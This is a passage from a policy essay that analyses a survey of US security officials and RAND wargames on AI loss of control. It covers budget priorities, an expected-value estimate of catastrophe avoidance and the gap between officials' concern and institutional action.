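Another game designer, Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped create a board game about the AI race, said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) that safety can sometimes still get priority if players count it as part of national security. He cited Britain, which had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Relabelling safety as security may help players win an argument in a game, but it can also narrow the work to threats from other people, which security officials already rank first.

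### What officials would pay for

Only one question in the survey resembled a budget decision. Respondents divided 100 points of funding among six ways of combining AI with other technologies. AI for software and cybersecurity got an average of 22 points, compared with about 17 if the points had been divided equally. Most people spread the rest fairly evenly over biotechnology, quantum technology, robotics, sensors and autonomous weapons. Research on controlling AI was not an option. Respondents also didn't have to cancel an existing programme to fund a new one, which is the hardest part of a real budget.

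The games have the same weakness, because players asked for backup systems for the whole economy without seeing a price. Money is also easy to find once a crisis has killed people. Players acted as cabinet members, who in reality would leave the details to the comptroller and the services. The RAND scenarios begin after things have gone wrong, so they draw attention to emergency plans and repairs more than to research that might have prevented the crisis. RAND chose loss of control as the subject, so the game is not evidence that officials expect it.

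A better test would use the people who assemble the Pentagon's budget. Researchers could give them a fixed total and offer them a programme on controlling AI, which they could fund only by giving up a specified number of aircraft or missiles. Researchers could also tell half the players, chosen at random, that China had started a similar programme, to see whether rivalry increases support for safety research or only for weapons.

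The survey answers allow a rough estimate of what avoiding a catastrophe would be worth to the United States. While 26% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more, most of the others chose between 1% and 5%. Suppose the chance is only 1% and the catastrophe kills 10 million people, spread evenly across the world's population. About 420,000 of them would be Americans. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, avoiding that 1% risk would be worth $42 billion to the United States, or nearly $2 billion a year until 2050. The yearly figure is about forty times the cost of a $45 million round of AI Forge projects. The catastrophe could be far larger, which would raise the estimate, but the research might remove only a small part of the risk, which would lower it.

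### Concern without action

The survey's foreword is by Philip Reiner, who runs the institute, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven. They call the gap between the security community's judgment and its institutions' behaviour "the finding underneath all other findings". Like Andrew Marshall, they think the most dangerous mistake is misjudging how well one's own institution can adapt.

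The gap is real but smaller than they suggest. They write that the community has already reached a verdict, yet its members disagree about how likely a loss of control is, how much risk to accept and whether to favour speed or safety. An institution that hesitates may therefore be reflecting its experts' views fairly well. So may one that spends on cyberdefence before it spends on controlling AI, since respondents ranked adversaries as the greater threat.

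Disagreement explains less about testing. Respondents broadly agreed that testing works but complained that the government lacks the means to do it, and players in exercises on two continents ran into the same problem. The obstacle here is more likely to be a lack of authority. Many respondents no longer work in government, and those still there answer to a defence secretary who has told them to accept imperfect alignment. Their answers were also confidential, and the institute observes that the strong support for mandatory regulation in its anonymous results has not led to broad public calls for it.

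Games and surveys might help officials agree in advance on what would make them act. The European players lost time arguing about whether they were in a crisis, and many American respondents could not name a threshold for acceptable risk. RAND's game designers expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, so they recommend preparing plans now.

Plans can be ready within months, but research takes longer to start. The median respondent expects human-level AI in 2032. A programme proposed in mid-2026 would receive its first money only about four years before then.
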